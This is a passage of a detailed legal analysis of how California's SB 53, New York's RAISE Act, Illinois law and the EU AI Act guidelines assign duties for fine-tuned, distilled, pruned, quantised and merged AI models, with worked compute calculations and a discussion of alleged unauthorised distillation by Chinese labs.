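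The wording gives little support to the fear that developers must report on versions of their models that others have modified. The duty to report depends on "deploying" a model, and the natural reading is that the developer who deploys the model must report. If a stranger modifies an open-weight model and posts the new version, the stranger has made it available, not the original developer. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* similarly concludes that SB 53 does not impose "downstream liability" on developers.

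The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations asked the legislature to clarify that a developer's obligations do not extend to models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified, according to a joint letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee considered the letter at its hearing on 11 September 2025, but legislators had last amended the bill on 5 September, according to the version history in PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. The absence of the clarification from the bill therefore proves little, since legislators may have disagreed with the request, considered it unnecessary or run out of time.

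Outsiders' changes could still affect the original developer in two ways, the first being through its risk assessments. A developer that releases its weights can foresee that some users will try to remove the safeguards, so a careful assessment of the base model should consider this. But the developer is assessing its own release and doesn't have to repeat the assessment whenever someone else produces a new version.

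The second is through incident reports. A frontier developer must report critical safety incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". If a modified copy caused a catastrophe, the state could argue that the incident also pertained to the base model, especially if the dangerous ability came from the original training. The developer could reply that the copy was no longer its model. The act doesn't resolve this. But the 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, so the developer would not be in breach merely because it hadn't heard of a modification someone else had made.

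### Fine-tuning on the lab's own servers

Many companies fine-tune a model without receiving its weights. The customer uploads examples to the lab's fine-tuning service, the training runs on the lab's computers, and the customer uses the new version over the internet. This makes it less obvious who modified the model and who deployed it.

The customer may have "initiated the training", because it chose the data and started the job. It may also have used the computing power, as a developer does when it trains on rented chips. But the lab supplies the training method, runs the software and keeps the weights. Under the own-compute reading, the question rarely matters in practice for the customer, because its fine-tuning will almost never approach 10^26 operations.

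The question is more awkward for the lab, which is already a frontier developer. It makes the modified version available to a third party, the customer, for use. This fits the statutory definition of deployment, which does not require a public release or more than one user. On a literal reading, the lab must publish a report on each substantially modified version of its model that it provides to a customer.

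The lab could argue that it has already reported on the base model, which it deployed partly so that customers could modify it, and that any further modification is the customer's. This is plausible, but the lab still stores the new version and gives the customer access to it. The lab could also rely on the exception for access whose primary purpose is "developing or evaluating" the model. That should cover access while the customer is training and testing its version, but probably not once the customer uses it in a product.

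The main practical limit is that the modification must be substantial. Teaching a model a company's house style or document formats probably does not change it enough to meet any of the published tests. A large lab could also use its framework to explain how it treats customers' versions. For example, it could test in advance how far its fine-tuning service can raise a model's dangerous capabilities, then check only the individual jobs that exceed set limits.

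The redaction rules suggest that the drafters did not have private versions in mind. A transparency report must give the model's release date and intended uses, which a customer may want to keep secret. The lab may redact its own trade secrets, but the act does not mention a customer's. The lab might therefore have to disclose a customer's confidential product unless another ground for redaction applied, such as public safety or a duty under another law.

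A literal reading would also create an odd difference between hosted and open-weight models. The original developer owes no new report when a customer downloads an open-weight model and substantially changes it, but may owe one if the customer makes the same change through the developer's service. This makes some sense, because the developer can inspect and test a version that it hosts. But the rule would require more paperwork where the developer has more control, and could do so for a great many private versions. The state would therefore have good reason to interpret the duty narrowly, at least for minor customer changes.

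### How SB 1047 treated derivatives

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, was much more explicit about fine-tuning. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the bill as it stood in June 2024, three months before Governor Newsom vetoed it. That version applied to a "covered model", defined as one that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million worth of computing to train. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became the developer of a new covered model.

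Below that threshold, a fine-tuned copy was a "covered model derivative". The term also covered unmodified copies and copies changed without fine-tuning, for instance by adding tools, removing safeguards or combining the model with other software. It would have included many agents that run on unchanged weights. The original developer would have had to take reasonable precautions against critical harm from its model and the associated derivatives.

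SB 1047 would have given clear answers to two of the three cases above. Fine-tuning a large base model with 2 × 10^24 operations would have produced a derivative, for which the original developer kept some responsibility. Fine-tuning the same model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations would have produced a new covered model and made the modifier responsible. The bill would probably have missed the second case, or at least left it unclear, because the fine-tuning rule applied only to covered models and the base model, at 7 × 10^25 operations, was not one.

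SB 1047 and SB 53 differ most for modifications that use between 3 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations. A company that used 5 × 10^25 operations to modify a covered model would have been a developer under SB 1047, but it is not one under the reading of SB 53 that counts only the company's own compute.

Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, so the drafters of SB 53 knew how to regulate derivatives by name and set a threshold for fine-tuning. They did neither, which supports the view that SB 53 does not generally cover companies that fine-tune other developers' models. The omission is even stronger evidence against Chilson's fear about the original developer, because SB 53 contains nothing like the earlier bill's duty to guard against harm from derivatives.

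The comparison doesn't prove that SB 53 excludes derivatives altogether. SB 53 was a new and much narrower bill, so the drafters may have dropped these provisions to make it shorter or more acceptable to the governor, without deciding how every modified model should be treated. A supporter of the cumulative reading could also argue that the counting sentence replaced the old fine-tuning threshold. The changes to SB 53 between July and September 2025 are better evidence of who is covered, because the drafters were revising the disputed definitions.

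## Is a distilled model covered?

A distilled model usually falls outside the three state laws, even if its teacher is a frontier model. The laws count the computing power used to train a model, and a student model can learn a great deal with about a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold. The main exception is a student that begins as a cut-down copy of its teacher, because the teacher's training then probably counts too. New York briefly had a clause that covered distilled models by name, but legislators removed it in March 2026.

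### Three ways to distil a model

Researchers originally developed distillation to shrink a model while keeping similar abilities, as Toner (2026) explained in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee. People now use the word for several techniques, and the differences between them matter under the state definitions.

The oldest distillation technique trains the student model to match the teacher's probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. If the teacher assigns 60% to "shore", 30% to "bank" and 8% to "edge", the student learns to reproduce all of those figures, whereas ordinary text would show it only the word the writer chose. Training reduces the sum −Σ p(x) log q(x), where p(x) is the teacher's probability for token x and q(x) is the student's. The sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match.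 A developer normally needs the teacher's weights to use this technique, because commercial services rarely reveal the full probabilities.

Another technique uses only text the teacher generates. The student trains on the teacher's answers, worked solutions or records of agent tasks as it would on any other text. Anyone who can send questions to the teacher can do this, including a competitor.

A developer can also start from the teacher's weights and delete the layers or other parts that contribute least, which is called pruning. The developer then usually trains the smaller model on the teacher's probabilities or written outputs to recover some of the lost ability.

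SB 53 counts the original training run and any later modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Training a student on a teacher's probabilities or written outputs doesn't change the teacher. If the student starts from random weights, it has no preceding model and its training is a new original run. If the student is already a trained model, that model is the preceding one. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples written by its R1 model. Under SB 53, the preceding models would be Qwen and Llama, not R1.

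Pruning is different because it modifies the teacher itself. The pruned student has a preceding foundation model, and the statute has no discount for the weights the developer deleted. A pruned copy of a frontier model is therefore probably a frontier model too, if it is still general-purpose. On the better reading of the California and New York laws, the company that pruned it is a frontier developer only if it has used enough computing power itself. So two students of the same size and ability, made from the same teacher, could differ in legal status because one started from random weights and the other from the teacher's.

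California could argue that the total includes the computation that produced a teacher's outputs, because a model "trained using" those outputs was also trained using that computation. The statute provides that the total "shall include" the listed kinds of training, and courts often read "include" as introducing an incomplete list. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act expressly counts the generation of synthetic data, while the state laws don't mention it.

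That argument is reasonable for the computation the teacher uses to generate text for the student, but much weaker for the computation used to train the teacher. Public text now includes a lot of AI writing, so a rule that counted a teacher's entire training computation toward any model trained on its output would have no obvious limit. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) calls the count cumulative, but only across the stages of one model's training, not a separate teacher's.

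### A worked example

Suppose a lab used 3 × 10^26 operations to train a teacher model with 2 × 10^11 active parameters. Active parameters are the weights a model uses for each token, which can be fewer than its total because many large models use only some of their weights at a time. The lab then trains a student model with 3 × 10^10 active parameters on 5 × 10^12 tokens, a tenth of them generated by the teacher.

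As a rule of thumb, a model with N active parameters uses about 2ND operations to read or write D tokens, because each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. Training on those tokens also requires a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each weight. This takes about another 4ND operations, for a total of about 6ND.

| Stage | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
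| Training the student | 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^12) | 9 × 10^23 |
| Writing the teacher's share of the data | 2 × (2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^11) | 2 × 10^23 |
| Total for both stages | | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Total if the teacher's own training counts | 3 × 10^26 + 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.011 × 10^26 |

The first two stages together come to 1.1% of the state threshold. If the teacher's training counts too, the total is three times the threshold, and nearly all of it comes from work the lab did before the student existed.

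The rules leave out some computation, such as the extra needed for very long texts and for reading the prompts, but including it would rarely change the result. If the lab discarded nine of every ten passages the teacher wrote, the writing would take 2 × 10^24 operations and the total would still be 2.9% of the threshold. The total would be the same if the teacher supplied probabilities for all 5 × 10^12 tokens. This teacher would have to write about 2.5 × 10^14 tokens, 500 times as many as in the example, for the writing alone to reach 10^26 operations.

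So counting the compute the teacher uses to generate training text makes almost no practical difference, and whether an ordinary student model is covered depends on whether the compute used to train the teacher counts. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) advises that companies which only use, license, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. A company that trains a student model does more than that, but a student at 1.1% of the threshold would not alone make the company a frontier developer.

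### New York's removed clause

New York's legislators tried to solve the problem with a second definition of "frontier model". Governor Hochul signed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) on 19 December 2025. The first definition in the signed version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The second covered any model made by "applying knowledge distillation" to such a model, if the distilled model's compute cost exceeded $5 million.

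The act defined knowledge distillation as "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". This covers training on either the larger model's probabilities or its written outputs. But supervised learning means learning from examples of the right answer, so the definition arguably leaves out reinforcement learning in which the larger model only grades the smaller one's attempts. The act also did not explain how similar the capabilities had to be. An outsider would struggle to prove that one model was larger than the other, since many companies keep the size of their models secret.

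The $5 million minimum was a late addition. The bill as introduced in the New York State Assembly covered any model distilled from a frontier model, however little it cost. A reader commenting on *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a June 2025 essay by the blogger Zvi, explained that without the minimum, a hedge fund that had spent $100 million on its own specialised models might have come under the law because an intern spent a few hundred dollars distilling a large open-weight model.

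Even under the final clause, the duties applied only to a "large developer", which had to have trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. Distilled models above $5 million counted towards that sum, but a company that made only distilled models costing $6 million each would have needed 17 of them to pass $100 million. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions that opposed the bill, missed this condition. The Alliance's *Don't let the RAISE Act drive New York's innovators, researchers, and businesses* says the act would regulate anyone who spent more than $5 million on a frontier or distilled model.

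The student in the worked example would probably not have met the $5 million minimum either. Under the act, compute cost meant the cost of the final training run at American cloud prices. If a chip achieves 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 9 × 10^23 operations cost about $1.25 million. The cost of generating the teacher's outputs would not have counted, because that was not part of the student's final training run.

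Lapowsky writes in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act...* that legislators included the clause so that New York's rules would apply to companies such as DeepSeek, but it might not have covered them. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at about $5.6 million, which is just above the minimum for a distilled model but far below the $100 million total required of a large developer. The clause would mostly have affected labs that had already spent that much on frontier models and were now distilling their own. Zvi reached a similar view in June 2025, based on estimates from an AI model, o3-pro, that probably no models met the clause at the time and that most later ones would likely come from companies that also trained the large models.

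The distillation clause disappeared when the governor replaced nearly the whole act. Lapowsky reported in December 2025 that Hochul had proposed replacing the act's text with that of SB 53, which has no distillation clause. An anonymous source told Lapowsky, "They just let China off the hook." MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that New York governors can sign a bill on condition that legislators pass agreed changes, known as chapter amendments, in the next session. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) carried out the agreement by repealing the article and adding a new one.

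There seems to be no recorded reason for dropping this clause in particular. In her approval message, quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), Hochul objected that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". That objection could apply to the distillation clause or equally to many others. The AI Alliance had complained that the bill put distillation at risk, because an open-weight developer would have to foresee dangers from every smaller model that others distilled from its own. This complaint had some basis in a separate provision, which required large developers to test whether their model could "be used to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. The amendments removed that provision too.

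Cooley reports that the amendments removed the "knowledge distillation prong", and MultiState concludes that the law no longer covers distilled models. This is right for an ordinary distilled model, but one whose own training takes more than 10^26 operations is still a frontier model, and a pruned copy of a frontier model may be one too.

The legislative history also weakens the case for counting a teacher's training toward a distilled model's compute. New York's original act already covered any model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations. If those words had included the teacher's training, nearly every distilled model in the second definition would already have met the compute test, and the drafters would have had little need to mention distillation. The deletion of the distillation clause is weaker evidence, because legislators adopted California's text as a whole and may never have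 debated the clause separately. It is also poor evidence of what California's legislators meant.

New York's financial regulator can write rules under the amended act, but a rule that covered distilled models again would conflict with the statutory definition and invite a lawsuit. The Illinois General Assembly's text has no distillation clause either, and its definitions count the same stages of training as California's.

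Summaries written between the signing and the amendments can be unreliable. In *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues combine the new $500 million revenue test with the old distillation clause, a pairing that never became law. They say they relied on reports of the negotiations because the final text was not yet available.

### A lab's own small models

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) states that labs routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. These versions are attractive for agents because an agent may call a model hundreds of times in one task.

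A lab that distils its own frontier model used the computing power that trained the teacher, so it does not present the main obstacle to covering companies that fine-tune another developer's model. But the state would still have to show that the student "was trained using" that computing power, and the argument is weak for a student with new weights. Such a student is neither a new frontier model nor, on the natural reading, a modified version of the teacher, so the lab owes no transparency report on it.

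A pruned student is more likely to need a report. But if it counts as a modified version of the teacher, it may be exempt under the lab's own test for substantial modification. Google DeepMind's test for a new full assessment is based on gains in capability or performance, and a pruned model is usually weaker than the original. The state could respond that a model with a tenth of the weights and a new name is a new frontier model, which needs a report whether or not its abilities have grown.

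Other duties are also weaker below the threshold. The statutes define catastrophic risk to include only risks from frontier models, so the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would not normally apply to a claim about a small student model. California and Illinois encourage, but do not require, frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving smaller foundation models. The AGORA text of SB 53 also encourages developers to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice.

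Labs have published safety information about small models without a legal duty to do so. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 covered several smaller versions alongside the main models. In October 2025, Anthropic published a separate system card for its small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that the model posed only limited risks of helping to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and released it under a less strict safety standard than its larger models. Both documents date from before SB 53 took effect, and the small models they cover are not necessarily distilled. A lab could stop publishing this information without breaking the state laws, unless it had promised in its framework to publish it.

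A lab might reasonably test a student less than its teacher. If the teacher lacks the knowledge to help with a biological weapon, a weaker student trained only on the teacher's outputs probably lacks it too. This inference is riskier if the teacher has the knowledge but refuses to share it, because the student may not learn to refuse as reliably. Researchers have also examined whether students pick up a teacher's unsafe traits. A published card would at least show whether the lab had tested the student or relied on the teacher's results.

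### Students trained without permission

Several American companies and agencies alleged in 2026 that Chinese labs had distilled American models in breach of the companies' terms. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. All three had targeted abilities that agents need, such as reasoning, tool use and coding. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

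OpenAI wrote to American lawmakers in February with similar allegations, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*. In September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

The American government took the companies' side. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), a joint advisory from September, names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that these six extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy.

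The accused side disputes both the alleged facts and the accusers' motive. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian calls distillation a common way to compress models and describes the accusations, which by June included one against Alibaba, as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

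Anthropic has a commercial interest, but it gave fairly specific grounds for its claims, including account data it traced to particular researchers at DeepSeek. The claim that distillation explains much of the Chinese labs' progress is harder to assess. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the published disclosures do not measure how much the wider Chinese industry depends on distillation.

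Even if every allegation is true, the state transparency laws have little to do with the dispute, because they don't regulate where a developer gets its training data. A rival's student is covered if its own training passes the threshold, whether or not the teacher's owner gave permission. The copied outputs add almost nothing to the operation count. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 10,000 tokens, and the teacher was the one in the worked example, generating all those tokens would take 6.4 × 10^22 operations, less than 0.1% of the threshold.

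The lab whose model was copied does not have to report the copying either. SB 53's incident rules cover unauthorised access only to a model's weights, but distillation through fraudulent accounts copies a model's behaviour while the weights stay on the lab's servers. The security practices that a lab must describe in its framework also concern unreleased weights, not outputs.

New York's original act would have gone further here too, because it counted "unauthorized use of a frontier model" as a safety incident if the use provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Anthropic argues that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against uses such as bioweapons development. A lab with evidence of that danger in a particular distillation campaign might have had to tell the state within 72 hours. The March amendments removed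 this kind of incident along with the distillation clause.

Official responses to model extraction have so far relied on kinds of law other than transparency duties. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) describes a White House memorandum from April and a bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which a House committee has advanced. The bill would require the government to assess attempts to extract models, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. These measures aim to stop and punish copying, but would not require anyone to disclose publicly how the resulting model was tested.

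But distillation could affect what American labs publish about their own models. A lab that fears copying has a reason to withhold technical details, and the state laws let it redact trade secrets from a transparency report. Toner warned the Senate committee that companies must not use intellectual property concerns as an excuse to withhold information that helps governments and the public understand the risks. Under all three laws, a redaction must be necessary to protect the trade secret, and the lab must keep the unredacted information for five years.

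## When does a modified model get a new provider under EU law?

In the European Commission's view, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version only if it has changed the model significantly. The usual sign is that the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few companies that fine-tune models come close to this. When the original provider trains its own model further, by any amount, the Commission treats the result as the same model, and the provider's duties continue.

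The AI Act contains neither rule. One recital mentions that companies may modify or fine-tune models "into new models", but Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the act does not settle who is responsible for them. Both rules come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces the duties of model providers, and it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

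The July 2025 text still appears to be current. The official page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) dates the guidelines to 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates them to 28 April 2026 and 18 July 2026 in different passages, but describes the same criteria. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation, changed the AI Act itself in July 2026, but the changes Mayer Brown lists mostly concern high-risk systems and the labelling of AI-generated content, not modified models.

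### The one-third rule

The Commission calls a company that modifies another provider's model a downstream modifier. The company becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification causes "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". Generality is the range of tasks the model can do. Systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models.

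Because such changes are hard to measure, the guidelines add an "indicative criterion", which is met when the modification takes more than a third as much compute as training the original model did. The threshold is relative because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so the parameters cancel out when a modifier trains all of the weights. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore meets the criterion roughly when the modifier trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did.

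If the original developer used 15 trillion tokens, a modifier would need to use more than 5 trillion to become the new provider. DeepSeek trained its Qwen and Llama versions on roughly 800,000 examples. At 5,000 tokens each, those would come to 4 billion tokens, less than 0.03% of 15 trillion.

The three cases that tested the state definitions come out as follows under the EU rule.

| Base model (FLOP) | Added by the modifier (FLOP) | Share of original | EU one-third rule | State laws, counting only the modifier's own compute |
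|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^24 | 0.7% | Not a provider | Not covered |
| 7 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | 71% | Provider | Not covered |
| 3 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 37% | Provider | Covered |

In the second row, both companies have duties under the EU rule, whereas neither does under the better reading of the California and New York laws. The first company is the provider of a model with systemic risk because the model's training compute, 7 × 10^25 operations, exceeds the EU threshold of 10^25. The company that modifies the model becomes the provider of another model with systemic risk.

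It is less clear whether a smaller modification can make a company a provider. Under the guidelines' wording, the test is whether the modification significantly changes the model, and the compute figure is only evidence of that. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* likewise calls the one-third figure a "rule of thumb". The guidelines also state that each case needs its own assessment. But in its published answers to common questions, the European Commission describes the threshold almost as the rule itself, saying that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A company below the threshold can therefore expect the Commission not to treat it as a provider, but a court might disagree.

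It is also unclear who counts as the modifier when a customer uses a lab's fine-tuning service. The Commission decides this case by case, and a footnote to the guidelines suggests that control over the model's weights may be an important factor. A lab that keeps the weights on its servers may count as the modifier even though the customer supplied the data and started the job. The customer's version would then be part of the lab's model. The same is true if a contractor trains the model on the lab's behalf.

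### When the original figure is unknown

Many developers do not disclose how much compute they used. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines replace it with a legal threshold:

- for a model with systemic risk, the line is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24;
- for any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

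The Commission normally considers a model general-purpose if it was trained using more than 10^23 floating-point operations and can generate language, or images or video from text.

These substitutes can change whether a company that modifies a model becomes its provider. Suppose a developer trained a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and another company modifies it with 5 × 10^24. If the company knows the original figure, its threshold is 1.33 × 10^25, and the modification, at 12.5% of the original compute, is well below it. If it doesn't know the figure, its threshold is 3.3 × 10^24, and the same modification makes it the provider of a model with systemic risk, even though the weights and the risk are identical.

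The range in which this can happen widens with the size of the original model. For a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, it runs from 3.3 × 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, a factor of 30. The substitute is cautious because it assumes the original model only just reached the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the original was well above that threshold, the modifier bears the burden of the developer's secrecy.

The effect on ordinary models may matter more in practice, because reaching the threshold costs less. At the chip speed and rental price in the distillation example, 3.3 × 10^22 operations cost about $46,000, which many companies could spend on fine-tuning. If they knew that the original model's training took, say, 5 × 10^24 operations, their threshold would be 50 times higher.

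A modifier can often estimate the original model's training compute. For large dense models, the common type that uses all its parameters for every token, the guidelines give the same formula, so anyone can calculate the compute if the developer has published the model's size and the amount of training text. For example, 4 × 10^11 parameters and 1.67 × 10^13 tokens give 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate needs to be accurate only to within 30%, and the company in this example could tolerate a larger error, because its 5 × 10^24 FLOP would exceed a third of the original compute only if the original had taken less than 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

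### The original provider's later versions

The one-third rule does not apply to the company that made the base model. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run that builds its general abilities. Anything the provider then does to the model, before or after release, belongs to the same lifecycle "rather than giving rise to new models". According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the final guidelines with the consultation draft, the final text made explicit that the rule applies only to downstream companies.

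A lab that fine-tunes its general model for use in a coding agent therefore still has one model under EU law. It doesn't have to notify the Commission again, but it must keep the technical documentation up to date, apply its copyright policy to the new training data, and continue to assess and reduce systemic risks. This avoids a difficult question under the state laws, which is whether a version is "substantially modified" enough to need a report. But a very different version, made with as much computing power as the original, may never appear as a new model in the Commission's records.

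The lifecycle rule also affects deadlines. Providers of models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the act, and the guidelines extend this to such models "throughout their entire lifecycle". On that wording, a version released in 2026 could still have the later deadline if the lab built it on the same pre-training run as a model it already had on the EU market in July 2025. A model from a new pre-training run would start a new lifecycle, so the later deadline would not apply to it.

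### Distilled, quantised and merged models

Under the annex to the guidelines, a student model does not inherit its teacher's training compute. The annex lists "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation" among the items that a provider need not count. The state laws leave this question open. Under the guidelines, advice to include the original model's compute is wrong for an ordinary student that starts from new weights.

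The main rules on counting towards the 10^25 threshold are these:

| Computation | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Training the student's own weights | Yes |
| Training the teacher | No |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including data later discarded | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training existing weights that the new model reuses or merges | Yes |
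| Training a separate model that scores outputs during reinforcement learning | No |
| Safety evaluations and other purely diagnostic tests | No |

If a company generates 100 samples with a teacher model and keeps the best ten, it must count the computation for all 100. The annex makes no exception for text that another company's model produced, so a company that buys training data through a commercial service may have to estimate the size of a model it knows little about.

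For general-purpose models without systemic risk, "training compute" has a narrower meaning. It covers only the operations that directly contribute to updating the weights, so it excludes the compute used to generate synthetic data.

The student model in the worked example on distillation used 9 × 10^23 operations in its own training. That is above 10^23, so the student is probably a general-purpose model under EU law, and a company that developed it from new weights and sold it in the EU would be its provider. The one-third rule would not apply, because the company would have made its own model rather than modified another. Including the operations the teacher used to generate text, the total is 1.1 × 10^24, well below 10^25, so the company would normally have only the basic duties.

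The answer is less certain if the same lab made both teacher and student. The guidelines define "model" broadly because techniques such as distillation, quantisation and weight merging make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. If the student belongs to the teacher's lifecycle, the lab must treat it as a version of a model with systemic risk. If the student's own training counts as a large pre-training run, that run starts a new lifecycle with lighter duties. The annex gives some support to the first view, because it excludes the parent's training compute "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". But those words could also refer to self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs.

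Under the annex, if a developer builds existing weights into a new model, "for example through weight initialisation", the compute used to produce those weights counts toward the new model's total. A pruned copy's total would therefore probably include all of its teacher's compute, although the guidelines do not mention pruning.

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits so that a model can run on cheaper hardware. The annex has no separate rule for quantisation. A quantised copy reuses the original weights, so the original training compute still counts towards its total, and the conversion adds little or no compute. If the original provider quantises the model, the result is still the same model. If someone else does, the one-third rule will almost never make them a provider.

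Merging can take a model past one threshold but not the other. Suppose a company averages the weights of two compatible models that each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The merged model has a cumulative total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the act presumes that it has the capabilities of the most advanced models, though neither parent reached that threshold. Yet the company did almost no training, so under the one-third rule, it is probably not the provider. Fine-tuning can produce the same result. Adding 2 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10^24 takes the total past 10^25, but the addition is only 22% of the original compute. The Commission could apply its general test and find a significant change in systemic risk, but the guidelines do not address these cases.

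### What the new provider owes

A modifier that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model takes on the basic duties only for what it changed. It must document the modification for regulators and for companies that build on the model, and its copyright policy and public summary must cover the data it added.

A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU. A modifier that releases the model and its weights under a free and open licence, and makes no money from access to it, does not need the representative or the two kinds of documentation, but still needs the copyright policy and the public summary. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) limits a modifier's commitments in the same way.

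These rules apply only if the modified model is still general-purpose. The Commission gives the example of a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but falls outside the rules because it can only transcribe speech. The software company in the hospital example could argue, as it could under the state laws, that its model is no longer general-purpose. That argument has the same weakness here, because fine-tuning usually leaves most of a model's general ability intact.

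The duties are much heavier if the base model has systemic risk. The act then presumes that the modified model has it too, and the new provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the one-third threshold or learning that it will. The notification must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how it was estimated. The new provider also takes on the evaluation, risk, incident and security duties that apply to all providers of models with systemic risk, and the guidelines do not limit these to the modification. That makes sense, because a company can describe its new training data separately from the old, but it has to test the model as a whole to find out whether it can help with a cyberattack.

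The new provider may try to show that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models, perhaps because the modification removed some capabilities. It must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. Citing safeguards does not help, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage systemic risk rather than proof that there is none.

If a modification stays below the one-third threshold, nobody has to produce a separate document about the modified model, but the original provider keeps part of the responsibility. The Commission argues that duties should transfer above one third because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications and allow for them in its own assessment.

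### Updates and variants under the Code of Practice

A provider can demonstrate compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission's AI Office supervises. Its safety rules, set out in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), apply to models with systemic risk. A signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report before putting such a model on the market, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that conclusion would no longer hold.

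The report must describe every version of the model on the market or in use and explain how their risks and safeguards differ. It must also outline how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. After release, the code normally requires the company to give outside evaluators access to the most capable version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards.

A signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. Among the examples Samwald and colleagues give are:

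- material changes in the model's capabilities or behaviour through further post-training;
- access to additional tools;
- more computing power when the model runs;
- a material change in how the model is used or built into AI systems;
- serious incidents or near misses;
- evidence that earlier evaluations were inaccurate.

The examples of new tools and extra computing power cover changes to agents that SB 53 may not treat as modifications at all.

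If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, the code requires it to complete the full risk assessment and the new report before releasing the change. OpenAI's rule on this timing is vaguer. The company may reuse any parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate. If grounds for an update, such as an incident, emerge later, the code allows a reasonable time to complete the work. The company must send the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it internally. A signatory acting in good faith may take up to 15 business days if it supplies an interim report.

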